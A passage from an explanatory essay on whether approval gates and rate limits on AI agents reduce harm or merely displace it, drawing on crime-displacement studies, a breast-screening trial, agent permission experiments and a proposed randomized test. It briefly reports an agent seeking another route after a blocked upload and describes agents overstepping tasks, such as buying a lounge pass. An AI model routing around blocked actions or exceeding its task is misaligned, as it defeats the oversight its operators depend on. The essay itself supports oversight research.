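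Suppose incidents on guarded actions fall from 40 to 20, those on unguarded routes rise from 10 to 22, and those in the comparison group stay at 100. Dividing each count by the comparison group's 100 makes the top of the fraction 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 and the bottom 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. The quotient is −0.6, so 60% of the incidents removed from guarded actions moved to the unguarded routes.

| Quotient | Meaning, if incidents on guarded actions fell relative to the comparison group |
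|---|---|
| Above 1 | Unguarded routes improved by more than guarded actions |
| 0 to 1 | Unguarded routes improved too, but by less |
| −1 to 0 | Part of the gain moved |
| Below −1 | More incidents appeared than disappeared |

The comparison group matters most when conditions change. Suppose that in the second month incidents in the comparison group double to 200, while guarded incidents stay at 40 and unguarded ones rise from 10 to 44. The quotient is still −0.6. A company without a comparison group would see no improvement on guarded actions and might abandon friction that had halved guarded incidents relative to the comparison group. Similarly, DORA's surveys of software teams could not settle whether approvals help, because they could not show how the same teams would have done without them.

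The quotient is misleading if friction fails. When incidents rise on both guarded and unguarded routes, dividing one increase by the other gives a positive number that looks like a benefit. The quotient also doesn't measure the size of the overall effect. For that, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, recommends another measure from Bowers and Johnson, the total net effect. In the example, it is the 20 incidents avoided on guarded actions minus the 12 added elsewhere, or 8.

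Incidents also differ in severity. If those on unguarded routes do twice as much harm on average, the quotient for harm is −1.2 and the friction made things worse overall. The quotient is also unreliable when there are few incidents. If incidents occur independently, counts as low as these are compatible with almost no movement or with more harm moving than the friction prevented. A company should therefore pool data from several months or teams before relying on the result.

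The result also depends on which unguarded routes the test covers. In a study of crime around rebuilt public housing, Cahill drew two rings around each site, out to 1,000 and 2,000 feet, because crime is more likely to move a short distance than a long one. For the server agent, the nearest routes are those that can do the same job, such as a pre-approved script or an engineer's personal account. Other companies' agents are further away, but they may matter if they depend on the same service.

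### Does harm usually move?

When a crime is made harder to commit, it moves elsewhere less often than most people assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by improving locks. Many checked for more than one kind of movement, which gave more than 500 observations. Crime moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times the project had not targeted. When crime did move, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime.

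The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives several reasons why crime may not move when security increases. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and they move only if the new crime is worth the extra risk and effort. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Offenders may also overestimate how far the new security extends, which would explain why its benefits spread.

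According to the guide, some displacement is undetectable, for instance when offenders switch to crimes that victims rarely report. The results also depend on which kinds of displacement researchers looked for. Almost half of the observations concerned movement to another place, which occurred in 23% of them. Only 31 concerned movement to another time, which occurred in 36% of them. Movement to another time is the least studied kind of displacement, but it is especially relevant here because delaying an agent's action moves it to another time by design.

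A large experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither, for eight months. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but much of it, especially property crime, appeared to move nearby. The results rule out a drop in total crime of more than 2 to 3%. They also found suggestive evidence that murders and rapes fell by about 5% across the city, perhaps because crimes of passion depend more on the immediate situation than planned thefts do.

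The Bogotá experiment deserves more weight than a typical evaluation in the review because the city assigned streets at random and the researchers looked for spillovers across the whole city. But the two sets of findings are consistent if the amount of harm that moves depends on how persistent the motive is. Friction on agents is probably also more likely to move harm when it blocks an action that serves a persistent goal than when it blocks a slip. If the server agent misreads a name and tries to delete the wrong file, blocking the deletion may prevent the harm. When the gateway blocks one method of completing a task, however, the agent may look for another, as the agent at Anthropic did when its upload to an internal drive failed.

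### A trial that measured what reduced scrutiny missed

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden is a good example of how to test a system that gives some cases more scrutiny than others. Two radiologists normally read each scan there, and the trial tested whether AI could decide which scans needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

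*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI group in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Readers were supposed to examine the scan themselves before viewing these marks.

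| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings, found more cancers, and had almost exactly the same rate of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. If reading most scans only once had caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, some of those would have shown up as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group.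 That difference could easily be chance, but the result ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

A test of friction on agents should follow the cases that receive less scrutiny as well as those that receive more, and wait long enough for mistakes to become visible, as the researchers did here. They also needed a very large trial, because fewer than two women in a thousand had an interval cancer.

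MASAI did not isolate the benefit of matching scrutiny to risk, because the AI also helped radiologists find cancers. It did not test scaled friction either, because scrutiny followed the risk of each scan, not changes in the environment. The software was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of scans, so the radiologists' workload was predictable. If a faulty scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients had pushed half of the scans to a score of 10, the number of readings per scan would have risen from about 1.1 to 1.5, and the hospital would have had to find extra readers. Radiologists also have much longer to do a second reading than engineers have to respond to a failing website.

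### The nearest tests on AI agents

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial that varied friction as the AI agents' environment became more or less uncertain and measured total harm. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured how many dangerous commands people and software blocked, but it did not measure delays or unfinished work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer. In its experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven oversteps. A third group first set "allow",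 "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversteps blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules saw far fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action, but they let more oversteps through. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them more careful with the ones they got, and they approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead, they had approved 133 when prompted, so the rules mostly postponed the decision until the prompt appeared.

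Yan measured necessary actions completed and time spent as well as oversteps blocked, which captures more of the possible harm than most studies do. Completion stayed high in all three groups. But not every overstep is harmful. One that nearly everyone approved, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, might well have been useful. Also, conditions did not change during the day, waiting had no consequences, and later participants all joined the group with rules instead of being assigned at random.

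In the robot simulation from *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, total cost included a fixed penalty for handing over a decision. As the robot acted alone more often, collisions rose from 7% to 35% of runs and the average cost rose from 1.52 to 3.73. Both also rose substantially when the researchers made the robot drive straight ahead when unsure instead of waiting safely. They tested changed conditions only on recorded data, outside the simulation. In those tests, uncertainty scores still ranked mistakes fairly well when the input was degraded, but were almost useless at detecting new kinds of activity. Because the handover penalty was fixed, the simulation could not show harm moving to a queue.

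### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need realistic outages, real reviewers, and friction that varies independently of everything else. The server agent's company could build copies of its system with simulated customers and staff each copy with forty agents and two engineers. Each team would work a shift under one of five rules, assigned at random.

| Rule | Friction on actions that are easy to undo |
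|---|---|
| None | The agents act alone |
| Constant | The same share of actions needs approval at all times |
| Scaled approval | More actions need approval when a detector reports volatility or unfamiliarity |
| Shuffled approval | As much friction as under scaled approval, but at random times |
| Scaled limits | Rate limits tighten when the detector reports trouble, and no reviewer is involved |

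Irreversible actions would need approval under every rule. The most important comparison is between scaled and shuffled approval, because scaled approval might reduce harm just by adding friction, regardless of when it is added. To keep the amount of friction equal, each shuffled team could follow the approval schedule of a scaled team that had faced a different series of events.

Some shifts would bring a familiar traffic surge, others would introduce a new database that runs steadily but behaves differently, and others would make a shared database fail so that restarts stop working. The test should also include false alarms from the detector during calm periods. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a way to create such shifts. It pairs command-line tasks so that an assumption behind the agent's usual strategy fails in one version, but the goal remains achievable. An agent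 that restarts servers in both versions has failed to adapt, because another repair was available.

The company should assign friction to whole teams, since agents that share engineers affect each other. If half of a team's agents ask questions, the engineers may overlook trouble with the other half, and comparing the two halves would make friction look better than it is. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* describes an experiment on job assistance in France that dealt with this problem. The researchers first randomly set the share of young job seekers who would receive help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then randomly chose who received it. In a further set of teams, the company could likewise apply friction to a randomly set 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agents. If agents without friction do more harm as the share of their teammates with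 friction rises, friction is moving harm onto them.

The main outcome would be total harm from all five sources, including harm that appears in the days after the shift. The researchers should set the value of each kind of harm beforehand, because a small change in the value assigned to a minute of an engineer's time could reverse the conclusion. They should also set the detector's threshold and the exact instructions to the agents in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should publicly commit to such choices before collecting data, because experiments with agents offer many opportunities to adjust the set-up or analysis until a result appears.

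If scaled approval led to less total harm than both constant and shuffled approval, its timing would justify building a detector. If shuffled approval did just as well, the company wouldn't need one. If scaled approval reduced the agents' mistakes but left total harm unchanged, it would only have moved the harm, and the breakdown across the five sources would show where. Scaled limits might then work better, because they don't add to the engineers' queue.

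The experiment would have to be large. If the standard deviation of total harm per shift equals its average, a test needs about 390 shifts under each rule to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Replaying the same events under every rule could halve that number if the events explain half of the variation in harm. A live test would be more realistic, but a company with one serious outage a month would need more than 30 years to observe 390 under a single rule. Companies would therefore have to pool their outages or rely mainly on simulated ones.
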